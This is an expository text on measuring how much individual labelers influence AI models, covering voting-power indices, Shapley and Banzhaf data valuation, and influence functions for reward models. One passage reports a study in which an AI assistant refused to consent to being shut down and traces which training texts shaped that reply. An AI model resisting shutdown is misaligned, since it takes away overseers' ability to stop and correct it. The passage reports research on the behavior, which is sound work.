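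Exact ties in large groups are too rare to count, so researchers estimate how often they happen from near-ties. Gelman and colleagues' 2002 paper reports that none of about 20,000 contested elections to the US House of Representatives in the previous century ended in a tie, but about 500 had a margin of less than 1,000 votes. If margins in that range are equally common, a tie should occur about once in 80,000 elections.

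They also simulated the 2000 presidential election 500 times, each time adding random shifts to the actual results for the nation, each region, each state and each congressional district. Voters in New Mexico, where the race was close, were far more likely to be pivotal than voters in Massachusetts, and state size made no clear difference. An analyst could do the same for labelers by adding shifts for the type of question, the annotation firm and the individual. The identifiers matter most here, because without them the analyst cannot tell whether the same people or firms keep voting together.

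### When votes move together

Correlation also raises the question of whether the chance of being pivotal is the right thing to measure. *Discussion topic* (Machover and colleagues, 2007), a short note for a workshop debate, describes five voters who decide by majority, at least four of whom always agree. Nobody is ever pivotal, so everyone's measured power is zero. The note calls it absurd to conclude that these voters have no influence.

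Counting how often people get the outcome they voted for does not measure their voting power. Someone whose vote has no effect, but who always happens to agree with a dictator, gets the outcome they voted for as often as the dictator does.

Another option is to compare how often the model answers when a given labeler says yes with how often it answers when that labeler says no. If the labeler votes independently of the others, the difference between these conditional averages is exactly the labeler's chance of being pivotal. Otherwise, the difference also reflects anything correlated with the labeler's vote. For example, a labeler who always agrees with the dictator gets a difference of 1, the highest possible value, without having any effect on the outcome.

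*Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2007) gives an example in which a complete record of votes is not enough to determine a voter's influence. Three US Supreme Court justices, Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg, decide by majority. Each votes yes half the time, and Ginsburg votes independently of the other two. Thomas votes the same way as Scalia 90% of the time. This could be because he follows Scalia's lead or because the two share an ideology, and the pattern of votes would be the same in both cases.

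Bovens and Beisbart measure a justice's influence by how much the chance of the outcome would have changed if that justice had voted the other way, taking into account any other votes that would have changed as a result.

| Measure | Scalia | Thomas | Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being pivotal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Difference between conditional averages | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Influence if Thomas follows Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
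| Influence if they share an ideology | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If Thomas follows Scalia, a switch by Scalia usually changes Thomas's vote too, but not if the two only think alike. Finding out which is true requires causal information, such as who votes first, or an experiment that changes one justice's vote.

This may be easier with labelers than with judges. Labelers who work separately and never see one another's answers cannot follow a leader, so any agreement must come from shared instructions or similar views. A labeler's chance of being pivotal then matches their influence, as it does for the justices who share an ideology. But InstructGPT's labelers shared a chat room, where one person's question about a hard case could have changed how others judged it.

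The case of the five voters then seems less paradoxical. Bovens and Beisbart calculate that if each voter follows those who voted earlier, influence falls from 2/3 for the first voter to zero for the last. But if all five independently apply the same guideline, zero may be the right figure for each, even though the result would change if several switched together.

### What a priori power is for

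Defenders of the indices can accept the election data and still use them. Felsenthal and Machover describe a priori power as prescriptive, a tool for designing and judging rules. From 1973, the four largest members of what is now the European Union had 10 votes each in its council of ministers. This made them equal in roughly the way that citizens are equal before the law, though their influence still differed because some governments have more skillful diplomats or more allies. Felsenthal and Machover also use a priori power as a benchmark, because comparing it with measured power shows how much voters' preferences and relationships add or take away. And when nobody can foresee what people will vote on in the long run, they think equal probabilities give the best available estimate.

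Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution should not follow passing opinion, and they note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for their lopsided politics. But they think the assumptions behind a rule should hold on average in the real world. They add that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Such a model can allow neighbors' votes to be correlated, and models of this kind can produce the square-root law, the 1/n rule or anything in between.

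This is a serious problem for the square-root law, which depends entirely on how often large groups split evenly. It does not affect conclusions that hold for every combination of votes, such as the conclusion that Luxembourg had no power from 1958 to 1972. A priori power is a reasonable guide for a developer choosing a quota before any labels exist, but finding out whether a particular labeler made a difference requires knowing how the others voted.

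### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, fit both kinds of power into a single definition. They start with an actual or expected outcome and ask what it would have been if one player had acted differently, which they call the shadow outcome. The difference between the two is the player's power in that situation. Power in advance is the average of this difference over whatever is uncertain:

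μ_i = E[D_i(ξ)].

Here ξ stands for the uncertain facts, such as the other players' votes or preferences, and D_i(ξ) is the difference player i makes given those facts. If ξ is a set of fair coin flips, μ_i is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, up to a constant factor. A different distribution for ξ gives the Shapley-Shubik index, and probabilities estimated from records of independent voters give empirical decisiveness. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) expresses the same link by counting the outcomes open to a voter. A pivotal voter has two possible outcomes to choose from and any other voter has one, so the expected number of outcomes is one plus the chance of being pivotal.

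Because D_i can be any size, the definition also covers graded outcomes. In one of Napel and Widgrén's examples, three players vote on a position between 0 and 1, and the middle player's favorite position wins. If that favorite shifts slightly, the outcome shifts by the same amount, so the middle player's power is 1. A slight shift by either of the others has no effect. If all three draw their favorite positions independently from the same range, each is in the middle a third of the time, so each has an average power of 1/3.

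The definition also applies to people who have no vote. In another example, an agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, four of whom must accept it. If everyone's preferences are spread evenly over the scale, a small shift in the agenda setter's favorite position moves the outcome by an average of 0.625 times the size of the shift, compared with 0.15 times for a voter. A developer who chooses which answers labelers compare may well have a similar advantage.

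Napel and Widgrén developed their approach partly in response to an earlier index based on how close outcomes are to what a player wants. They object that it measures success, which is getting the outcome one wanted whether or not one caused it. In their example, a group of boys votes each afternoon on what to do, choosing from their leader's proposals. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. Because he tends to like what his brother likes, he scores higher on the index than the boys who vote.

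Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that a measure of power should leave out preferences, because power is an ability, like the solubility of salt, and people have it whether or not they use it. Napel and Widgrén reply in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) that some salts are more soluble than others. Measuring how much power someone has requires deciding how much weight to give each situation, and Napel and Widgrén give no weight to situations that cannot arise when people act on their preferences. On this view, being able to break a tie adds nothing to a labeler's power on questions where the other labelers never tie.

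To use the definition, an analyst has to know what the outcome would have been if the person's input had been different. For a majority vote, the analyst can find this by recounting the votes. For a trained reward model, the analyst has to retrain the model or estimate the result of retraining.

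## Shapley and Banzhaf values for training data

Machine learning researchers apply the formulas for voting power to trained models and call the result data valuation. The players are training examples, or the people and firms that supplied them. The outcome v(S) is the score of a model trained only on the data from group S, usually its accuracy on test questions kept out of training. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced the best-known version, Data Shapley, in 2019. Its proposed uses include paying people for their data, choosing which data to keep and finding mislabeled examples.

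The formulas are the same as for voting, but being outside the group S means something different. In a vote, players outside S vote no, while in data valuation they are absent and the model is trained on the remaining data. A data value therefore measures the effect of taking part, whereas a power index measures the effect of voting yes instead of no.

### Three ways to average the same contributions

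A semivalue is a weighted average of a contributor's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on group size:

φ_i = Σ w(s) × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

As before, the sum runs over the groups without i, and s is the size of S. No weight is negative, and the weights of all the groups add up to 1. The three most common choices are

- Shapley: the weights of the Shapley-Shubik index, which give every group size the same total weight,
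- Banzhaf: the weights of the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, which give every group the same weight,
- leave-one-out: w(s) = 1 for the group of all the other contributors, and 0 for every smaller group.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label a batch of comparisons for a reward model. Ana and Ben judge similar prompts, and Chloe judges different ones. The accuracies below are invented.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on test comparisons |
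|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ana | 70% |
| Ben | 70% |
| Chloe | 62% |
| Ana and Ben | 74% |
| Ana and Chloe | 78% |
| Ben and Chloe | 78% |
| All three | 84% |

Ana adds 20 points on her own, 4 when Ben is already there, 16 when Chloe is, and 6 when both are. Her Shapley value is 20/3 + 4/6 + 16/6 + 6/3 = 12. Her Banzhaf value is the plain average of the four numbers, 11.5. Her leave-one-out value is 6, the amount she adds when both Ben and Chloe are there.

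| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 12 | 12 | 10 | 34 |
| Banzhaf | 11.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |

Leave-one-out ranks Chloe first because Ana and Ben can largely replace each other. The other two values rank her last because they also count groups in which only one of Ana and Ben is present. Leave-one-out is the right measure of the effect of removing one labeler's data from the finished dataset. The other two are more informative about how useful someone's labels would be when it is unclear who else will contribute.

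Shapley and Banzhaf values are close here, but they can diverge when there are more contributors. With 1,000 contributors, the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on groups of fewer than 100, while the Banzhaf value puts almost all of its weight on groups of 450 to 550.

### What the axioms provide

The Shapley value is the only way of assigning values that satisfies four axioms. Under the dummy-player axiom, a contributor who adds the same amount to every group receives that amount as their value, so data that never changes the score is worth zero. Symmetry gives equal values to contributors who would add the same amount to any group, as Ana and Ben do. Linearity means that if a score is the average of several others, each contributor's value for it is the average of their values for those scores. An analyst can therefore calculate values for each test question separately and combine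 them later.

The fourth axiom, efficiency, requires the values to sum to the total improvement. In the example, accuracy rises from 50% to 84%, and the three Shapley values add up to 34 points. A developer could therefore use the values to divide a fixed budget exactly. With $3,400 to spend, the developer could pay Ana and Ben $1,200 each and Chloe $1,000.

Semivalues are the measures that satisfy the other three axioms, whether or not they satisfy efficiency. Banzhaf values do not satisfy efficiency, and in the example they leave 1.5 of the 34 points unassigned. Wang and Jia report an argument in *Data Banzhaf* (2022) that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, since accuracy is rarely a sum of money and many applications use only the ranking. A measure of influence does not need efficiency either. When all three people in the earlier vote said yes, none of them was pivotal, and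 there was no fixed quantity of influence to divide.

### Data Banzhaf and noisy scores

Wang and Jia tested how much data values vary between training runs on the same data. They used 20 images, five of them mislabeled, from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They calculated the images' values in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average correlation between the rankings from different runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

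They explain the difference with a quantity called the safety margin. It applies to pairs of examples, i and j, where adding i instead of j raises the score by at least τ on average at every group size. The n examples can form 2^n groups, and each group has a true score and a score from an actual training run, which contains some error. The distance between the true scores and the measured ones is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The safety margin is the smallest distance that could reverse the ranking of i and j, for the least favorable pair and the least favorable true scores.

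Any semivalue compares i and j by taking a weighted sum of score differences. An adversary trying to reverse the result with as little error as possible would put the errors where the weights are largest. Leave-one-out is easy to reverse because it compares only two scores, one for the model trained without i and one for the model trained without j. When the weights are equal, no score difference matters more than any other. The safety margin is proportional to the sum of the weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is largest when all the weights are equal. The Banzhaf value uses equal weights, so it has the largest safety margin of any semivalue.

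With ten examples, Wang and Jia's formulas put the Shapley margin at 5.8 times the leave-one-out margin and the Banzhaf margin at 16 times. With 100 examples, the ratios are about 70 and more than 500 trillion. The last figure overstates how well Banzhaf values tolerate error, because the distance covers all 2^n scores, and ordinary errors in that many scores add up just as fast. The typical error per score that Banzhaf values tolerate is a fixed fraction of τ however many examples there are, while the error that Shapley and leave-one-out values tolerate shrinks toward zero as the number of examples grows.

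The guarantee is also for the worst case, and Wang and Jia acknowledge that real training noise may be less damaging. A stable ranking may still be a poor one, so they tested the rankings on 13 datasets by training models that saw high-value examples more often. Banzhaf values gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13, though often by small margins. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf values, 63.5% with Shapley values and 60.9% with no weighting. The results for finding mislabeled examples were mixed. Banzhaf values did best on six datasets, but on a fraud dataset they scored 0.47 and Shapley values scored 0.65, where 1 means finding every wrong label without a false alarm.

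### Reducing the number of models to train

Nobody can train a model on every possible group of examples, so analysts use samples. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes how the original Data Shapley method puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time and records how much each improves the model's score. Later examples tend to add less, so the method stops partway and counts the remaining contributions as zero. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results.

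Banzhaf values can be estimated with fewer trained models. An analyst forms random groups by flipping a coin for each contributor and trains one model per group. A contributor's estimated value is the average score of the models that included their data minus the average score of those that did not. Every model is used in every contributor's estimate, so the number of models needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of contributors. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue can be estimated as a difference between two such averages.

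Suppose a developer has 40 labelers and trains 400 reward models, each on data from a random half of the labelers. If accuracy varies between these models with a standard deviation of one percentage point, each labeler's estimated value has a standard error of about 0.1 points. This takes far fewer models than the trillion or so needed to calculate the values exactly, but a single labeler out of 40 may well have an effect smaller than 0.1 points.

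In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) estimate Banzhaf values more accurately from the same number of evaluations of v(S). They prove that the values are the solution to a linear regression in which each group is one observation, v(S) is the quantity to predict, and each contributor is coded +1/2 if present and −1/2 if absent. Their method fits this regression to a random sample of groups, pairing each group with its complement, the group of everyone left out. With 20 evaluations per player, the median squared error was at most 0.12% of the squared size of the true values on all eight datasets, compared with 3.7% to 5.5% for Wang and Jia's method. The players in these tests were the input features of a model, such as a patient's age, so the results may not carry over to training data. The regression works best when contributors overlap and interact little, so that a group's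 value is close to the sum of its members' separate contributions.

A k-nearest-neighbor classifier needs no training. It stores its examples and labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar ones. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) proves that calculating exact Banzhaf values for these classifiers is hard in general, because the neighbors' votes may have different weights. But when all the votes count equally, the paper's algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the number of examples. It handled a million examples within a ten-hour limit, while checking every group one by one failed with as few as 30.

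**Language models.** Methods for language models often value the data using a substitute that needs less computation than the full model. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes one approach that trains a simple classifier on the language model's internal representations and transfers the values from it, and another that has a language model estimate the values directly. The quality of the results depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real model.

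Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, work with the language models themselves. They use a family of methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and they train on one source of comparisons after another. If each stage of training reaches its ideal optimum, the effects of the sources simply add up:

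log π_S(y) = log π_0(y) + Σ [log π_i(y) − log π_0(y)] + constant.

Here π_0(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π_i(y) is the probability after training on source i alone, and the sum runs over the sources in S. The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between answers. Suppose a model starts equally likely to give answers A and B. If training on one source alone makes A three times as likely as B, and training on another alone makes B twice as likely as A, training on both gives A odds of 3 to 2, or 60% if these are the only answers.

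An analyst therefore needs only one trained model per source. With nine sources of comparisons from a public dataset, this meant nine training runs instead of 511. Because real training does not reach the optimum, Tamine and colleagues compared the reconstructed scores with those of models actually trained on groups of three, six and nine sources. For all four base models, the discrepancy was at most twice the difference between two training runs on the same data. An error of that size may be acceptable for a large source, but it could easily hide the effect of a single labeler.

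The method also describes training on sources one after another, so its values may not hold for a model trained on pooled data. If two sources are identical and each alone gives A odds of 3 to 1, training on one and then the other gives odds of 9 to 1. Pooling them and training once would ideally still give 3 to 1.

### Usefulness and influence

A data value based on accuracy measures how useful someone's data is, so even an exact value can fail to measure their influence on the model's answers. Suppose a reward model is tested on 100 contested questions, and Chloe's labels change its answer on 20 of them. If ten answers change from wrong to right and ten from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, and her leave-one-out value is zero even though her labels changed a fifth of the answers.

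"Right" here means matching the test labels, which also come from people. If most of those people share a view that Chloe rejects, her labels will more often move the model away from the test labels, and her value will be negative. Her value may be a fair judgment of her work on questions of fact, but when the question is how cautious a chatbot should be, it mostly measures whether she agrees with the people who labeled the test.

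Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a nearest-neighbor classifier with two possible labels, an example whose label differs from the test label can never turn a wrong prediction into a right one. Its value for that test question is therefore zero or negative, no matter how many groups it is pivotal in. Such a measure cannot distinguish someone who sincerely disagrees with the test labels from someone who labels carelessly. In a simulation in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), a data provider who corrupted some labels had their Shapley value fall to 57% of its level with uncorrupted labels and their Banzhaf value to 20%. A provider who honestly disagreed with the test labels to the same extent could expect similar drops.

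Replacing accuracy with the behavior in question solves this problem, and the rest of the formulas stay the same. For the borderline medical question, v(S) could be the probability that a model trained on S answers it. A labeler who favors declining will then tend to have a negative value, which shows that their labels make an answer less likely, not that the labels are bad. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues define v(S) just as broadly, and they stress that a value depends on the chosen score and is not an intrinsic property of the data.

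With this remedy, Chloe has a separate value for each behavior, and averaging them can bring back the original problem. If her labels make the model more willing to answer medical questions and equally less willing to answer legal ones, her average is zero. An analyst can average the sizes of the effects and ignore their signs, but the result is no longer a semivalue, and it loses both linearity and the fixed total. The signed values are also poorly suited to setting payments. If two groups of labelers influence the model equally in opposite directions, their effects may cancel out, so their values sum to zero and there is nothing to divide between them.

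The choice of behavior can also change who appears influential. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) ranks the same training examples twice, by their contribution to accuracy and by their contribution to F1, another common score for classifiers. On a breast cancer dataset, the two Shapley rankings had a correlation of 0.95. On a credit dataset it was −0.47, so examples that ranked high on one score tended to rank low on the other. The two Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, but on the eighth their correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.67 for Shapley. Rankings for two different behaviors could presumably disagree even more, since accuracy and F1 are both standard measures of correctness.

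Once the models exist, measuring additional behaviors takes little extra computation, because the analyst can score the same models again. Tamine, Vono and colleagues give the example of a developer who weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Because Shapley and Banzhaf values are linear, an analyst who has each person's value for both behaviors can calculate the value for any mixture of the two with simple arithmetic.

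A high value does not guarantee that someone belongs in the best dataset. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that its selection method clearly outperforms picking the examples with the highest Shapley values, in tests that include a seven-billion-parameter language model. In the example of the three labelers, Ana and Ben have the highest Shapley values, but their labels together give 74% accuracy, while Ana's and Chloe's give 78%.

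### Groups too small to train a model

Shapley values give a lot of weight to very small groups, which no developer would use to train a model. Suppose all three annotation firms favor answering the medical question, the developer follows the majority of whatever labels it has, and the model declines if there are none. Firm C's two labels are enough to make the model answer when no other firm takes part. Firm C's Shapley value is 1/3 and its Banzhaf value is 1/4, and both come entirely from this case. Its leave-one-out value is zero because the model still answers when only Firm C's labels are removed.

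*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) objects that the analyst often has to invent scores for small groups of records. For example, a standard regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution when there are fewer than 100 records. The analyst might then switch to a different kind of regression or treat the group as if it had no data. A widely used software package ignores groups of fewer than five by default, whatever the task. These choices can greatly affect the values, even though they don't affect the final model.

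Diehl and Wilson measured the effect by treating all groups below a cutoff size as untrained and varying the cutoff from zero to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, the median contributor's Shapley payment could change by about five times the average payment, and some payments by up to 15 times the average. An analyst could search for the cutoff that most favored certain contributors and defend it as a reasonable technical choice.

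Banzhaf rankings barely changed in this test because small groups have so little weight in them, but they were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when Diehl and Wilson varied the performance score instead. Leave-one-out avoids the small-group problem, since it uses only the full dataset and datasets with one contributor missing. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, suggest padding small groups with uninformative data, such as real examples with shuffled labels, until they are large enough to train on. This makes the scores well defined, but the analyst still has to choose the minimum size.

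### Copies and split identities

Leave-one-out handles redundant data poorly. When Zhang and colleagues duplicated every example in a small dataset, all the leave-one-out values fell to zero, because each example's copy could take its place. Most of the Shapley and Banzhaf values that had been nonzero stayed nonzero. Something similar can happen when several labelers judge the same answers in the same way, as annotation firms train them to do. Leave-one-out correctly shows that no single one of them is needed, but it also gives each of them the same value as someone whose labels had no effect.

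Shapley values have the opposite problem, since a contributor can gain by posing as several people. Burnat and Davidson give an example in which a model works only with data from both A and B, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts so that the model needs both of them. All three accounts are now indispensable and have a value of 1/3 each, so A collects 2/3 without supplying anything new. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no system can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by splitting.

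Under Banzhaf values, A gains nothing from this split. Each of A's two accounts is worth 1/4, which adds up to the original 1/2. With three accounts, the total falls to 3/8. But rescaling Banzhaf values so that they sum to a fixed budget can make splitting profitable again.

Lee, Tang and colleagues show that when each firm is treated as a single player, a firm can raise its expected total value by dividing its data among subsidiaries, provided that the benefit of extra data levels off in a typical way. They call this a shell company attack. To prevent it, they calculate the Shapley value of each example and define a group's value as the sum over its members, so regrouping the same examples doesn't change their total value. They prove that this is the only group value that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom that a group's value must not depend on how everyone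 else is grouped.

They tested the idea on an image generator they had trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. When they split Google's and Sprite's images into groups of 20 and 10, the older method gave those two brands larger shares of the royalties. Each received more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". With the new method, the shares stayed about the same after the split.

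Summing over examples does not stop people from copying valuable data, since each copy counts as a new example. Burnat and Davidson address this by grouping identical and nearly identical examples into clusters and calculating a value for each cluster. In a simulated market with eight providers, one who copied data and spread it over several accounts increased their Shapley payment by 74%. With clustering, that provider received 4% less than they would have by behaving honestly.

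Clustering does not help when a provider divides data among accounts without copying any of it, because nothing in the examples links the accounts. In the simulation, that kind of split still raised payments by about 60%. Loosening the definition of "nearly identical" increased the gain to 84%, because the method began to merge data from unrelated providers. Detecting such a split requires evidence about the people behind the accounts, such as identity checks or payment records. A developer may well have these for paid labelers but is less likely to have them for everyone who clicks thumbs-up.

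## Influence functions: the effect on the model that was trained

Shapley and Banzhaf values average a labeler's effect over many possible groups of labelers, but a developer trains the released model on labels from only one group. To learn how her labels changed that model, a labeler needs only the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the released model and the model that would have resulted without her labels. Influence functions estimate this effect without training the second model.

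### The case for studying one model

Complaints and credit usually concern a particular model. If a released chatbot tells a patient to take a double dose, an investigator needs to know which labels made that chatbot likely to give that answer.

Studying one model also takes fewer assumptions, because the other labelers' labels are on file and the analyst doesn't have to guess how they might have judged. In Napel and Widgrén's terms, the analyst compares the actual outcome with a single shadow outcome instead of averaging over many. But the result depends heavily on who else took part, as it did in the three-person vote.

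Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that because training is partly random, attribution methods have predicted how a new model would behave on average, not how a specific model would have changed. They propose "single-model" attribution, which keeps the starting values and the order of the data fixed, so any difference in behavior must come from the data. The question of what someone's labels did to a given model then has a clear meaning, although the answer may differ for another run.

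### Reweighting one example

The statistician Frank Hampel described influence functions in 1974 as a way to study how much an estimate depends on individual data points. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gives the derivation, which starts by changing the weight of one training example.

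Let θ be the model's parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Each of the n training examples has a loss L_i(θ), a penalty for predicting it badly. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L_i(θ). At θ*, the slope of J (its gradient, ∇J) is zero in every direction.

Now give example k a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε × L_k(θ). An ε of −1/n removes the example completely. The best parameters now depend on ε, and the slope of the new total must be zero:

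∇J(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇L_k(θ(ε)) = 0.

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H × dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. The second term becomes ∇L_k(θ*), because everything else in it is multiplied by ε. Solving for dθ/dε gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ*).

This is the rate at which the parameters move as the example gains weight. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the estimated shift when the example disappears. An analyst usually cares about some behavior f(θ), such as an answer's reward score, and the chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a change in that behavior:

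change in f after removing k ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ*).

The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss, which is like a valley with the trained model at its lowest point. Removing an example tilts the ground slightly and moves the lowest point. The same tilt moves it much farther in a wide, flat valley than in a steep, narrow one, where the rest of the data holds the model in place. The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature in every direction, and for how changing one parameter alters the best values of the others.

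### The estimate and an exact refit

With a single parameter, the Hessian is a number. In the earlier case of 100 labelers, 75 prefer answer A and 25 prefer B. The parameter is the difference d between the two answers' scores, and its best-fit value is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The slope of a labeler's penalty is the model's error on that labeler's choice. It is −0.25 for someone who chose A, since the model gave that choice a 75% chance, and 0.75 for someone who chose B. The curvature is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If one labeler who chose B leaves, the estimated change in d is 0.75 / (100 × 0.1875) = 0.04. If one who chose A leaves, it is −0.25 / 18.75 = −0.0133.

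The exact answer is easy to find here, because d is always the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B.

| Change to the data | Estimated change in d | Exact change in d |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one labeler who preferred A | −0.0133 | −0.0134 |
| Remove one labeler who preferred B | +0.0400 | +0.0408 |
| Switch one labeler from B to A | +0.0533 | +0.0541 |
| Remove ten labelers who preferred B | +0.40 | +0.51 |
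| Remove all 25 labelers who preferred B | +1.00 | no limit |

The estimates for one person are off by about 2% at most. They get worse as more people leave, because the formula extends a straight line from the original fit. When nobody who prefers B remains, the best-fitting difference is infinite, but the estimate is only twice the original difference.

A labeler in the minority has three times as much influence on the score as one in the majority. One might expect otherwise from counting pivotal voters, since neither labeler could change which answer comes first.

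### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

A language model has far too many parameters for this calculation. The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with 52 billion parameters it would contain about 2.7 sextillion numbers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) nevertheless produced influence estimates for a model of that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest model in earlier work had 300 million parameters.

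They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which handles the network's layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with about two million, plus a set of corrections. The estimates were about as accurate as those from an older method that took far longer. They also used keyword matching to pick out promising training texts, which avoided computing a gradient for every one.

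The researchers found that influence on a typical behavior is spread over many texts rather than concentrated in a handful of memorized ones. For larger models, the influential texts were related to the output in more abstract ways. In one test, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the assistant's reply, but one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer faces separation from its crew and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A text's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

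These results concern pre-training text, and the researchers could search only part of it. They left fine-tuning on human preferences to later work, so their findings don't show how much any labeler affects the model.

### Finding biased labels in a reward model

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to reward models. The loss L_k is the Bradley-Terry penalty for one comparison, and the behavior f is the total penalty on a separate set of trusted comparisons. A training comparison counts as harmful if giving it more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted ones.

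Compressing each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes made the influence calculation practical. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds. The method this approach builds on took 28.8 hours.

Their data came from a public Anthropic collection in which labelers had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies. Each experiment used 15,000 comparisons. The researchers simulated labeler bias by reversing some of the labels. For a bias toward length, they labeled the longer reply as better in a random fifth of the data, which reversed 6.56% of all labels. For a bias toward sycophancy, they reversed 4.17% of the labels to favor the reply that two language models had rated more sycophantic. They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters.

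The trusted sets were free of the bias in question. One held 2,629 comparisons in which the better reply was also shorter, and the other held 171 in which the better reply was also less sycophantic. The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label ranks as more harmful than a randomly chosen intact one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detection method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
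|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Distance from the trusted examples | 0.576 | 0.560 |

At the same rate of false alarms, the influence scores also detected more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did. But at the setting that caught 80% of the labels reversed for length, the method also flagged about a third of the intact ones. Only one in seven of the roughly 5,500 flagged comparisons had a reversed label. A developer could use such a list to decide what to review, but it would be weak evidence against any particular labeler.

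The method also found likely errors in the original data, where no labels had been reversed. Four reviewers, two of whom wrote the paper, judged replies without knowing the original labels. In the length experiment, they disagreed with 47 of the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. In the sycophancy experiment, the figures were 55 and 33.

The results depend heavily on the choice of trusted comparisons. When Min and colleagues replaced the set that favored short replies with one in which the better reply was longer, the detection score for length bias dropped from 0.800 to 0.202, which means the ranking was nearly reversed. Reversing the labels ranked as most harmful raised accuracy on the short-reply set from 49.9% to as much as 64.1%, but lowered accuracy on the long-reply set from 44.9% to 38.1%. As with data values based on accuracy,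 "harmful" means only that a label conflicts with the data the analyst has chosen to trust.

A second experiment makes that choice explicit. It simulates an expert, Alice, who can label only a small trusted set of 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels the 8,218 training pairs. Both see the same human ratings of each reply's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, from the public dataset HelpSteer2, but weight them differently. Across five versions of Bob, his labels match the ones Alice would have given about 73% of the time.

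Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and measured each label's influence on the model's errors on Alice's pairs. They split Bob's labels into a more harmful half and a less harmful half, and fitted new weights for Bob that best separated the two. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, and the reward model's accuracy on Alice's labels rose by 2.2%. Two distance-based methods lowered both. About 50 pairs from Alice were enough. Real labelers would be harder to correct, because they might also disagree about how correct or coherent a reply is. Min and colleagues acknowledge that few people would revise their approach using thousands of scores.

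Pruning preference data has so far produced smaller gains. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons between short summaries. Removing the 10% of comparisons ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test comparisons, this is about one standard error, and the authors say it is not statistically significant. To save computation, they left out the posts that the summaries described, so the model judged summaries without their sources.

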